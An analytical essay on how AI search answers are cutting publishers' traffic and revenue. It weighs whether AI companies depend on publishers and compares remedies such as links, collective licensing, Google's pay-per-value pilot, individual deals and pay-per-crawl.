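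The pattern had changed by the second quarter of 2026, when visits to People Inc.'s main sites were down 22% but revenue from ads sold through open automated auctions grew, according to Cross-Kovoor's *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow* (2026). The company must therefore have earned over 28% more per visit from these auctions (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28). Cross-Kovoor's headline calls this a "flight to quality", meaning that advertisers prefer well-known titles. If so, the gain comes partly at the expense of lesser-known sites, and not every publisher can repeat it. Total digital revenue rose by 6% and print revenue fell, according to Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

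Vox Media increased its affiliate revenue by 31% even though traffic to its New York magazine sites fell by over 25%. It did this largely by choosing more carefully which shops and affiliate networks to send readers to. But Camilla Cho, who runs the affiliate business, said a publisher can't make up for falling traffic this way forever, The Rebooting reported.

Subscription publishers have some of the best results. Tobitt (2026), in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*, reports that the Financial Times had record revenue of £566 million in 2025 and about 3.5 million people paying for its content and events. Hearst UK returned to growth after three years of decline, which Tobitt (2026), in *Mag giant Hearst UK returns to revenue growth*, credits to both subscriptions and staff cuts.

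News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, increased its revenue by 6% and its net income by 43% in the quarter to September 2026. But profit in its News Media division fell by 40% to $18 million, so the group's growth doesn't mean that all its newspapers are doing well.

In 2026, James Murdoch agreed to pay about $300 million for New York magazine and Vox Media's podcast network, and BuzzFeed's founder, Jonah Peretti, sold a controlling stake in the company to the media owner Byron Allen. Publishers are sold for many reasons, so these deals aren't good evidence that losing search visits puts publishers out of business. The Vox deal suggests that at least one investor thinks some publications are still worth a lot.

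### The Lenfest poll and the move to direct audiences

The Lenfest Institute's August 2026 article on its poll of American newspaper executives presents a less dire outlook than Lanzone's. Two-thirds of the executives said Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic. About as many expected search visits to fall by at least another 25% over the next year, and the rest expected them to hold steady. David Grant, who wrote the article for the consultancy that helped run the poll, suggests these executives may be too pessimistic.

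The loss they expect would still hurt a publisher with thin margins. If a newspaper gets a third of its visits from search and loses a quarter of those, its total visits fall by about 8%. In the worked example, that would cut the $30,000 surplus by $25,000. The poll covers only newspapers that are still open, and the article doesn't give the number of executives who answered.

There is better evidence that local news is less exposed than other publishing. Grant cites Index Exchange, an advertising exchange that counted requests to fill advertising slots at 1,200 publishers in 2025. Requests fell by 7% for news and politics and by 40% to 50% for health and careers, compared with an average fall of 14%. That fits the low rate of AI Overviews on political searches.

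Half of the executives said they were responding through email, text messages or their own data about readers. The Verge has reorganised its audience team to put loyal readers ahead of pageviews, according to Guaglione (2026) in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*. Some publishers now ask visitors to register before reading so they can contact those readers again, as Guaglione (2026) reported in *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls*. Condé Nast has had teams plan for no search traffic.

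Ed Hyatt, who runs search for The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, thinks the industry has too much "doomerism" about losing traffic. "Not every click is equal," he said (Guaglione, 2025, *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’*). He has a point, since a thousand people who read one article and leave may be worth less than a few dozen who subscribe. The research firm Mather found that publishers are losing casual readers faster than regular ones.

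But search also brings in future regular readers for free, and advertising for them is expensive. At a hypothetical 50 cents a click, 1,000 visitors would cost $500. Six of them would subscribe at INMA's median rate, so each new subscriber would cost about $83. That may be why the most common monthly budget for Google advertisements in the Lenfest poll was zero. Without search traffic, a new publisher may never build the kind of loyal audience that can sustain an established one for years.

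Publishers are also competing for the same subscribers. The media leaders who expected search referrals to fall by 43% ranked subscriptions as their top revenue priority, according to Search Engine Journal's *Survey*. Tobitt (2026) reported in *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’* that even People Inc., which has long relied on advertising, is introducing them. Lanzone objected in June that only so many publishers can sell subscriptions. Few people will pay for a dozen of them, and the Financial Times' success is little help to a site that people visit only for an occasional question, such as one about garlic. Cheap offers don't fully solve the problem either, since many of Gannett's new subscribers left once their introductory price ended, according to Poynter.

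That objection helps reconcile Lanzone's October warning with his other remark in June, that Yahoo was "pretty bullish" on news. He told Heath that more people than ever were producing news, many of them outside the companies that used to control it, and that distrust of the media was mostly confined to politics and current events. Yahoo can gather stories from these newcomers, so it can be optimistic about the supply of news without expecting its current suppliers to survive.

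## Whether AI search needs publishers to survive

Lanzone told advertisers in March that AI answer engines cannot exist unless publishers survive, so AI companies should help publishers for their own sake. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Answers about new events need new reporting.
2. Reporting needs income.
3. AI answers reduce that income.
4. Nobody else will replace the reporting that publishers stop doing.

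If all four are true, AI answers will get worse, but AI companies will suffer only if their users also notice the decline and go elsewhere.

There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites, although publishers' income has usually fallen by less than their traffic. Reporting needs income, but it doesn't have to come from readers' visits. Licence fees or taxes fund public broadcasters, and nonprofit newsrooms rely heavily on donations. It is much less clear that AI answers depend on new reporting, or that only publishers could supply it.

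### Old questions and new events

Suppose a town council votes to close the library. A language model trained months earlier contains nothing about the vote, so the AI search system has to find a page that describes it. If a local reporter was there, the system can fetch an article that explains who objected and why two councillors changed their minds. Otherwise, it may find only the council's minutes two weeks later, or nothing. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the information isn't on the web.

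The right month for planting garlic, by contrast, hardly changes, and AI companies have already copied many articles on the subject. They could answer the gardener's question for years even if every gardening magazine closed tomorrow. They would miss only new information, such as a variety that came out last spring or a disease that has just reached the region.

Google writes Overviews for most "how" questions but for few political searches. AI search depends more on news publishers than on how-to publishers, yet Overviews take fewer of the news publishers' visits. The publishers most exposed to AI answers are therefore often those whose closure would damage the answers least, at least for some years, which complicates Lanzone's argument.

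### What Microsoft and OpenAI staff wrote

Some people inside the AI companies have made the same argument as Lanzone. On 17 September 2026, an unredacted 92-page brief became public for the first time in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The other plaintiffs include the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*.

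Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote internally that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive", according to Katz (2026) in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor"*, gives a longer version, which predicts that the products would "get more and more substitutive as they get better", but attributes it to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Turley is more likely to be the author, since Abu-Fadel (2026) also names him in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*. The message is about the effect on publishers and doesn't imply that ChatGPT would get worse without them.

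A document written inside Microsoft, which sells AI search, goes further in making Lanzone's argument from self-interest. Its author wrote that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would "hurt the performance of our models and the entire web". The author also called it highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers", and described publishers and other creators as Microsoft's "content supply chain" (full passage in Koebler, 2026, *'Doom Loop'*).

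Who wrote it is less certain. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, credits a Microsoft director, while AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026) credits an unnamed executive. Constantin distinguishes the document containing "doom loop" from those of Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science. Many readers have probably assumed that Hecht was the director Landymore mentions, because the brief quotes him so prominently. Constantin also points out that he is a research scientist, not a member of the board.

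Hecht similarly wrote that language models without "ways of distributing economic value down the supply chain" necessarily threaten the economic stability of the people who create the content, Koebler reported. His more famous remarks are about fairness. He called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history", and wrote that millions of people would soon consider it "an astonishing theft". The second remark was a prediction about public opinion, though several headlines presented it as a confession.

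The remarks span several years. Koebler quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as writing that the company was building systems that "substitute for the labor" of the people who define a society's culture. Clark left to co-found Anthropic, which started in 2021, so he wrote this well before ChatGPT existed. Turley's remarks and the "doom loop" passage are about products already in use, so they probably date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

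The publishers' lawyers chose all these excerpts from a much larger set of documents and testimony, and they had no reason to include messages from colleagues who disagreed. People who write internal memos may also exaggerate a danger to get their managers' attention. But Microsoft's employees had data that outsiders lack. Constantin reported that, according to the company's own figures, its AI assistant Copilot cut click-through rates for news by up to 94%. That supports the part of the loop in which publishers lose readers, but the claim that Microsoft's models would perform worse as a result was a forecast.

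OpenAI presents itself as an ally of publishers. On its standing page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company calls AI "a force for good in journalism", lists partnerships with news organisations since 2023, and points to the controls that let publishers block its crawlers.

In a motion filed on 4 September, OpenAI (2026) argued that its use of text "is not substitutive as a matter of law". The motion was part of the parallel cases brought by book authors, not a reply to Turley's message. In the news case, PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported that OpenAI had counted only 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. The count may matter for copyright, but it is weak evidence about the doom loop, because ChatGPT can tell someone how the council voted without repeating a sentence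 of the reporter's article.

### Why a company would damage its own supply

A company can know that it is harming its suppliers and still lose money by stopping, which may explain why Microsoft carried on even if people there saw the danger.

Suppose five AI companies have equal shares of the market. Each could give shorter answers that send more readers to publishers, at a cost of $10 million a year in lost users and advertising. Each company that does this keeps enough reporters employed to improve all five companies' answers, which is worth $6 million to each, or $30 million in total. A company that acts alone loses $10 million and gains $6 million. If all five act, each loses $10 million and gains $30 million. All five would be better off if they all acted, but each does best by leaving the effort to the other four.

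In general, a company gains by acting alone only if

*s* × *B* > *c*

where *B* is the total benefit of its effort to the industry, *s* is the share of that benefit the company receives, and *c* is what the effort costs it. The industry as a whole gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*.

*s* matters a great deal because one AI search company is much bigger than the rest. If Google received 60% of the benefit, it would gain $18 million at a cost of $10 million, and should help publishers even if nobody else did. A near-monopoly therefore has some reason to support its suppliers. Competition weakens that reason by raising *c*, since a user who gets an incomplete answer from Google can ask ChatGPT instead.

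Delay also weakens it. If the $30 million arrives only after five years, and companies discount future money at 15% a year, it is worth $14.9 million today (30 ÷ 1.15⁵). Google's 60% share would then be worth about $9 million, less than the $10 million cost. These amounts are invented, but a company in this position could agree with the whole "doom loop" passage and still reasonably do nothing.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with formal models. Boaz Taitler and Omer Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, imagine people who choose between a chatbot and a human forum. The model works in rounds:

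- In each round, people choose whichever service they expect to serve them better.
- Questions that people take to the forum produce new material, and questions they take to the chatbot don't.
- The chatbot gets more accurate as the forum's material accumulates.
- The company decides how many questions the chatbot should answer properly, and tries to earn as much as possible over all the rounds.

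A company whose chatbot answers every question from the start earns the most at first, but it draws people away from the forum the chatbot learns from. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the company can sometimes earn more in the long run if the chatbot doesn't answer questions on new topics right away, so that people discuss them on the forum first. Users can also end up better off, because the chatbot's later answers are more accurate.

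That is a precise version of Lanzone's advice, but it depends on the model having only one AI company. That company keeps the whole benefit of its restraint, so *s* is 100%. If rivals answered the new questions anyway, restraint would mostly lose the company customers. The forum's members also write for free, while reporters need salaries, and a forum can revive within days if people come back.

### Whether the loop becomes a spiral

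"Doom loop" suggests a decline that feeds on itself until nothing is left. Whether that happens depends on how readers react to worse answers.

Imagine a region where visits from readers pay for 100 reporters. AI search then arrives and takes 60% of the visits, so the next year there is money for only 40. With fewer reporters, the AI answers get worse. If readers notice, some of them go back to the publishers' own sites, and the publishers can hire again. Let the share of visits lost to AI be 60% when there are 100 reporters, and let it shrink in proportion as the number of reporters falls. Each year's number is then

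reporters next year = 100 − 0.6 × reporters this year

The number swings for a while and settles at 62.5, because 100 − 0.6 × 62.5 = 62.5. The first column of results below follows this rule. In the next column, readers never notice that the answers have got worse. In the last, they also visit publishers less as newsrooms shrink and have less to offer.

| Year | Readers return when answers get worse | Readers don't notice | Readers don't notice and also visit shrinking newsrooms less |
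|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 76 | 40 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | 67 | 40 | 3 |

Only the last column shows a downward spiral. If readers can tell a bad answer from a good one, the loop corrects itself, leaving fewer reporters than before, but still many.

A starting loss of 60% is also much too high for a typical publisher. If AI removes 34% of search visits, the upper estimate for the average website, and search supplies 40% of all visits, the publisher loses about 14% of its visits. The number of reporters then settles at 88 if readers return, and stays at about 86 if they don't notice. The number still falls by about half in five years under the last column's assumptions, so how readers react matters more than the size of the initial loss.

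Readers might not notice. Some claims in AI Overviews have no support in the cited pages, but most people won't find out because they hardly ever open those pages. Newsrooms also can't grow from 40 reporters to 76 in a year as easily as the table implies, and a publisher that has closed can't rehire anyone when its readers come back.

### Stack Overflow

The best-known case of AI reducing contributions to one of its own sources is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Its pages were useful for training language models, and ChatGPT then gave programmers a faster way to get the same help.

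*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the quality of posts, judged by other users' votes, didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT was displacing more than beginners' repeated questions.

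This is sound evidence that AI answers can reduce the supply of new material, but it doesn't show that the answers then get worse. Language models have become far better at programming since Stack Overflow's decline began, because AI companies found other ways to improve them. The companies can have a model write a program, run it and keep what works, so they need fewer human explanations.

An AI company can't learn news, such as how a council voted, by running tests on its own computers. If AI search does damage its own answers, it will probably first damage those about local events, where one reporter may be the only source.

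The Reddit study found a relative rise in comments after AI Overviews arrived, especially where people share opinions and experiences. AI search seems to hurt sites that supply facts more than discussion sites.

### Who else could supply the information

AI companies need only a few publishers to cover major news. Hundreds of outlets report the same election result, but an AI answer needs only one or two reliable accounts of it. A company could pay a news agency and a few large newspapers, and pay nothing to the rest. OpenAI does partner directly with news organisations, though its partners also include local newsrooms.

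Buying a few feeds would protect answers to common questions, but it would do less for answers about the town library vote. Perhaps a few hundred people will ever ask about that vote, so no AI company would lose much by answering badly, but those people may care about it more than about anything in the national news.

Official sources can fill some of the gap. Weather services publish frost warnings, leagues publish scores and courts publish judgments, and AI search can use all of these without a newspaper in between. AI may also make official records more useful, because it can read 300 pages of council papers that no reporter has time to read.

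But organisations rarely publish evidence against themselves. A hospital with a rising death rate may release the figures because the law requires it, while the reasons come out only when a reporter persuades nurses to talk. If publishers stopped that reporting, AI search could still give answers about the hospital that looked just as complete, but they would be based on what the hospital published itself.

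Forums and video supply things that newspapers don't, such as a review of a garlic press after a year of use or footage from someone who happened to be at a fire. But much of the discussion on them starts from somebody else's reporting. A YouTube presenter who explains a hospital scandal has usually read about it first, and loses that source if the newspaper closes. Counting forums and video as replacements for publishers therefore probably overstates what they would supply if publishers disappeared.

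Scarcity could also help some publishers survive. If half the newsrooms in a country close, original reporting from the rest becomes harder to replace, and AI companies should be willing to pay more for it. Abu-Fadel reported that Microsoft and OpenAI already put a price on content when they exchanged it with each other. David Buttle, who founded the publishers' licensing coalition Spur, argues that the defendants' own conduct proves there is a market price.

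A publisher earns more from more valuable work only if it can withhold that work from those who don't pay. A newspaper may spend a year on the hospital investigation, but within an hour of publication other sites will have repeated the main finding, and an AI company can take it from them instead. A single publisher therefore has little bargaining power even when its work is unique. Publishers also have trouble acting together, as AI companies do. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, complained to an industry congress that his profession had been "too fragmented" in its response to AI companies, in a speech that the Reuters Institute republished as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*.

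### How late the harm would show

AI companies' answers probably won't get worse until long after publishers lose income, which makes it harder for the companies to correct course in time. Publishers run on savings first, then cut the least popular reporting, and close only after that. Meanwhile, their old articles remain available, and AI search can keep using them for any question whose answer hasn't changed.

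Missing news is also hard to detect. An AI company can test whether its system gives the right score for last night's match, but it can't test its answers against a scandal that nobody uncovered. Users won't complain either, since they don't know there was anything to find. The answers could therefore get worse for the public without the company losing customers. In that case, Lanzone's appeal to self-interest would fail even if all four of his premises were true.

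A publisher that is losing money may have only a few months of savings, so if an AI company waited for visible damage, many publishers would probably have closed already. The company would then have to pay for new newsrooms, whose reporters had yet to earn the trust of sources such as hospital nurses. That would almost certainly cost more than keeping the old newsrooms open.

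## Sending readers back and paying for content

AI companies could help keep publishers in business by sending them more readers or by paying for the pages they use. Lanzone prefers the first, and in June he said he doubted that licensing could ever sustain the internet. But Yahoo now does both, and its AI search product, Scout, gives some idea of how much each can help.

### Scout's links

Scout, which Yahoo launched in January 2026, combines Anthropic's Claude with web pages from Microsoft's Bing and Yahoo's own data. Lanzone said building a model would be very expensive and that Yahoo could do more with the data it adds to other companies' models, according to the review *Yahoo Scout looks like a more web-friendly take on AI search*.

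When the reviewer asked about a winter storm, Scout gave a one-paragraph summary with three links highlighted in blue, followed by more detailed sections. The reviewer thought Scout did more for the web than any other AI search product up to then. In November, Yahoo claimed in a press release that Scout made links and sources more prominent than any other AI answer engine. Editor & Publisher reprinted the release as *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026).

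A prominent link only helps a publisher if people click it, and Yahoo doesn't appear to have published a click-through rate for Scout. The omission is conspicuous because Yahoo promotes the links as one of Scout's main advantages and could easily count the clicks.

Yahoo doesn't seem to have said how many people use Scout either. The 250 million figure in coverage of the launch is the number of Americans who use any Yahoo service. Schwartz (2026), in *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More*, reported that Scout had produced over 3 billion answers by 10 November. That is about 10 million a day, or 12 over nine months for each of Yahoo's American users.

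Even if each of those answers had sent someone to a publisher's page, publishers would have gained about 73 million pageviews a week, around 1% of the weekly total in Chartbeat's network. Most publishers would hardly have noticed, so Lanzone's remedy can only work if Google adopts it too.

Yahoo's latest changes to Scout could increase or reduce clicks to publishers' sites. A feature called Pivot Search lets people switch between a Scout answer and the usual list of links. But Yahoo is also adding Scout to its finance and sports pages, so people can ask why a share price moved without leaving the page. Some of them would otherwise have looked for a news article.

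Scout's launch announcement is hard to reconcile with Lanzone's argument. In it, Yahoo (2026) promoted a shopping version of Scout that compares products using expert articles and user discussions, and promised "No more opening endless tabs". Many of those tabs would have been reviews, and publishers earn no commission from readers who never open them.

At the Paley summit, Lanzone said Yahoo wanted to return to its old role as a gateway to the rest of the internet, Abu-Fadel reported. Yahoo gave up that role long before AI search. Liedtke recounts that it began as a directory that sent people elsewhere, then tried to become a site nobody would want to leave. Yahoo still earns money when people stay on its pages, so it will always have some reason to keep them there.

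### How many visits better links could recover

In 2026, Google also made links to original sources more prominent in its AI search features. By late October, it had not shown that the change sent publishers more readers, according to Abu-Fadel. No independent measurement of the effect seems to exist.

Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result or a cited source on about 9% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% on pages without one. Cited sources accounted for only one of those nine percentage points. For the new links to close the six-point gap, people would have to click cited sources about seven times as often.

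OpenAI's experience suggests that a design change can increase clicks considerably. When ChatGPT began turning brand names into links in May, the visits it sent to other sites rose 158% within a week, though many of the extra visitors landed on homepages rather than articles. If clicks on Google's cited links rose as much, they would occur on about 2.6% of visits, recovering roughly a quarter of what publishers lost.

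Surveys understate how hard it is to send readers back to publishers. A third of users told the Reuters Institute that they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Pew tracked what people actually did and found far fewer clicks. People probably remember the times they checked a source better than the many times they didn't.

Better design also can't help much when the answer gives readers all they wanted, or when a model answers from its training alone, without fetching a page to link to.

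### Whether Yahoo contradicts itself on payment

Yahoo supported payment for publishers well before Lanzone expressed his doubts. In September 2025, it backed Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format for machine-readable licence terms that publishers can add to their robots.txt files. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists a Yahoo employee on the format's steering committee. On the same day, the format's founders launched the RSL Collective (now the Internet Licensing Collective), a nonprofit that negotiates with AI companies for many publishers at once.

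One founder, Doug Leeds, used to run Ask.com, where Lanzone also worked, and the other, Eckart Walther, was once a product executive at Yahoo. These ties make Yahoo's decision to sign first weaker evidence of demand than a signature from Google or OpenAI would be, though they don't make the licence a sham.

Lanzone's remark in June, which Heath paraphrased rather than quoted, could mean that licensing would never reach enough publishers or never bring in enough money. The collective mainly addresses the number of publishers. According to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), it launched with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, and an AI company can license all of them with one contract. Brian Provost of Yahoo called this "a scalable way to access more trusted content".

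Yahoo's fee is secret, so the amount of money involved is still unknown. Lanzone can consistently believe that payments are worth making but won't save most publishers. But it is now harder for him to argue that small publishers have no practical way to get paid. That slightly weakens his case for links, which depends on payments not being enough.

### How the collective licence works

A collective licence covers the content of many publishers, and the fee is divided among them according to a set rule. Music has long been licensed this way. A radio station pays ASCAP, an American organisation that represents songwriters, instead of negotiating with each songwriter.

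Publishers can join the Internet Licensing Collective for free. John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, said in April that a publisher can join one month and leave the next, and can still make its own deals with AI companies (Veseling (2026), in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). These terms make it easy to recruit members, but they also weaken the collective in negotiations, because an AI company can sign separately with the few publishers it most wants and ignore the others.

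Yahoo pays a blanket fee for all the content in the collective. Leeds told Guaglione that the fee depends on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Scout earns from its users and advertisers. He also said "the percentage scales" as revenue grows. He may have meant that the rate rises, or only that the same rate yields more money. In either case, a new company with little revenue would pay little, and Leeds wants the licence to accommodate such companies.

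Publishers therefore share the risk that Scout makes no money. Yahoo wants Scout to be free for everyone, and at launch it was testing advertisements on only a small percentage of queries, Axios reported. An AI product with hardly any advertisements could replace many visits to publishers' sites and still generate almost no revenue to share with them.

The collective divides the fee according to how Scout uses each publisher's work. Retrieval, grounding, display and credit all affect the division. If the gardener asks when to plant garlic, Scout might retrieve ten pages, give four of them to the model for grounding, display instructions from two, and name only the gardening magazine as a source. In Leeds's example, which Guaglione reported, a publisher whose work only helps check a fact might get less than the Associated Press gets when an answer displays its detailed election results and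 credits it.

This rule makes sense because displaying detailed election results is much more likely to replace a visit than checking one fact. Paying extra for credited content is harder to defend, because a publisher that Scout names may already get some clicks from the link, while one that it uses without naming gets no clicks and a smaller payment.

A blanket fee also gives Yahoo no reason to use less of the publishers' work, because each extra page costs it nothing. Under a price per use, Yahoo could save money by choosing cheaper sources or writing answers from fewer pages. But under a blanket fee the publishers divide a fixed sum, so a site that publishes huge numbers of machine-written pages could take money from the others if Scout uses those pages.

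Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo pays, and his example ranks the different uses without pricing them. Boyden said the collective, like ASCAP, keeps a percentage to cover its costs, but did not give the figure. Yahoo was also one of the publishers the collective represented in April. If the rules count Yahoo's own articles when Scout uses them, part of the fee will go back to Yahoo.

The Yahoo agreement covers only publishers that have joined. It differs from an extended collective licence, which News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) describes as covering every copyright holder in a sector except those who opt out. The agreement pays for the use of articles in Scout's answers, so it presumably pays nothing for any articles that Anthropic used to train Claude.

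*How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that collective licensing could also raise antitrust problems because competitors would be agreeing on a price.

### A worked division

Suppose Scout earns $1 million in a month from 50 million answers, and the fee is 20% of revenue, or $200,000. The collective keeps 10% of the fee, which is the News/Media Alliance's example of what a licensing agent might charge. That leaves $180,000 for three publishers. A publisher gets one point when Scout uses its work to check a fact, and five when an answer displays and credits its work.

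| Publisher | Facts checked | Credited displays | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 40 million | 40 million | 240 million | $120,000 |
| Magazine group | 19.8 million | 20 million | 119.8 million | $59,900 |
| Gardening magazine | 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | $100 |

The $180,000 is divided among 360 million points, so each point is worth 0.05 cents and a credited display pays 0.25 cents. In the earlier example of a publisher's finances, each visit brought in 3 cents of advertising revenue, as much as 12 credited displays. The gardening magazine's $100 equals the advertising revenue from about 3,300 visits, so the magazine gains from the licence only if fewer than one in six of its 20,000 credited displays replaces a visit.

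The amounts are invented, but dividing money by use will always favour publishers that AI search uses often. The magazine's $100 is less than a twentieth of what it earns from advertising in a month. If the weight for a credited display rose from five points to ten, the magazine would get slightly less, because a larger share of its points comes from fact-checking. Even small changes in the rules move money between publishers, which is a good reason to make the weights public.

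### The estimate of 15% to 35% of AI revenue

On the day the collective launched, the analytics firm Mather Economics published an estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and that this market could be larger than all American display advertising within three years. Mather works for publishers, who would like AI companies to believe this figure, so it is better treated as an opening negotiating position than as a neutral forecast.

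Guaglione reported that Mather based the analysis on the current revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies earn money from many things besides using web pages to answer questions. For example, programmers pay them for help with code, to which a gardening magazine contributes very little. If a fifth of the revenue came from answers that rely on publishers' work, and publishers got 15% to 35% of that part, they would get 3% to 7% of the total.

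Mather's model also relies on scaling laws for training data. These are formulas for how a language model's errors decrease as it learns from more text. In a typical one, the part of the error that more text can remove is proportional to

*D*^(−*b*)

where *D* is the amount of text and *b* is around 0.3. Removing half the text increases this part of the error by about 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23). Removing 1% of the text increases it by only about 0.3%. All publishers together may therefore be worth a great deal to an AI company, while almost any one of them is worth next to nothing.

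That is a decent argument for collective bargaining, but it is about training. Under its licence, Yahoo pays to use articles in answers, where a single local report can be valuable if no other source covers the event.

The estimate also gives too little reason to think that AI companies will pay what content is worth. Most people, for example, pay far less for water than it is worth to them. Publishers could get a large share of AI revenue only if they could withhold their work from companies that refuse to pay, or if a court or a law forced those companies to pay.

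Boyden made a bolder forecast, calling licensing a "$100 billion opportunity for publishers". If he meant $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $290 billion at Mather's upper rate and about $670 billion at its lower one. He also said compensation was "effectively zero" for the vast majority of publishers.

Existing collective licences give little support to these hopes. In Britain, publishers have long shared the proceeds of blanket licences for copying, and their organisations have been developing one for AI training. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* described the payments as unlikely to be transformational if they resembled what those organisations already distribute. Lanzone's pessimism in June fits this record better than Mather's estimate.

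### Google's pay-per-value programme

Google has its own payment scheme, the "AI contribution pilot", which *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes based on industry sources and screenshots. Google pays a publisher when its content "significantly" contributes to an answer in an AI Overview, AI Mode or the Gemini assistant. Publishers who join see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's free tool for tracking a site's performance in search, but not how Google calculated it.

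Google calls the scheme an early pilot to test how to reward high-quality content beyond the traffic it already sends. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like legal cover than a meaningful payout.

Paying for value instead of raw use could be fair in principle. If an answer cites eight pages but takes nearly everything from one, that page's publisher deserves most of the money. But Google decides what counts as a significant contribution, and it saves money on every page it judges insignificant. The gardening magazine cannot tell whether a small payment means Google rarely used its articles or undervalued them.

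Google has made offers to at least dozens of publishers. The pilot extends well beyond news and has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones, so it reaches some of the sites that have lost the largest share of their search visits, few of which have individual licensing deals. It excludes publishers that Google hasn't approached and those whose work falls below its threshold.

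Google has also proposed deals in Britain that bring publishers short-term cash and some traffic. In *The prisoner's dilemma*, Ponsford (2026) asks whether these deals come at the expense of the news industry's future. As the title suggests, each publisher may gain by signing, regardless of what the others do. If they all hold out, Google might have to pay more, but a publisher that holds out alone gets no money and hardly affects Google. In June, Google was also seeking broader rights from publishers, including permission to train its models on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026).

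### Individual deals

Rob Kelly, who tracks the market, had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026. He said on a podcast, The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), that training was becoming a smaller part of these deals. This suggests that AI companies increasingly pay for current material to use in answers, which helps publishers that report news more than those whose best asset is decades of older articles.

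Publishers still regularly sign new deals with AI companies. Condé Nast signed a multi-year one with Meta, as *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported on 30 November. Other deals come out of lawsuits, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement.

Most companies keep the prices secret, so the best-known figures come from press reports in 2024 and 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. The Journal also put Amazon's payments to The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Adweek reported that OpenAI was paying Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) at least $16 million a year.

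These payments are large, but they make up a small share of each publisher's revenue. Amazon's payments come to a little under 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion. The $16 million is about $4 million a quarter, or roughly 1% of the digital revenue People Inc. reported for the last quarter of 2025. News Corp's payments are an even smaller share of its revenue.

In the earlier example, AI Overviews alone cost a website about 7% of its revenue if search supplied 40% of its visits. The site would need about seven licensing deals, each paying 1% of its revenue, to make up that loss. But licensing an existing article costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the payment is profit. For a site with a surplus of 10% of revenue, one deal would increase the surplus by about a tenth.

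Some deals pay a lump sum, some pay per use, and some combine the two. A publisher with a lump sum can plan around it until the contract ends. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* explained that payments per use are hard to forecast because they rise and fall with the popularity of another company's product. Daniel Kurnos, an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, told Digiday that it was "just too early to know" whether licensing would meet the hopes of USA TODAY Co. and IAC, which then owned People Inc.

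Lanzone is right that licensing won't scale through individual deals, which leave out nearly all publishers. An AI company has to pay lawyers and negotiators for each contract, and that expense is worthwhile for a deal with Condé Nast but not for one with a magazine that gets 5,000 pageviews a day.

### Payment per crawl

Publishers can also charge an AI company each time its crawler copies a page. RSL calls this pay-per-crawl and distinguishes it from pay-per-inference, in which the company pays each time it uses the content to generate an answer.

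Cloudflare introduced its own version in July 2025. The publisher sets a price, and when a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server returns a message that payment is required. If the crawler's owner has agreed to pay, the crawler requests the page again, the server sends it, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. In principle this works for the gardening magazine as well as for Condé Nast, because nobody has to negotiate.

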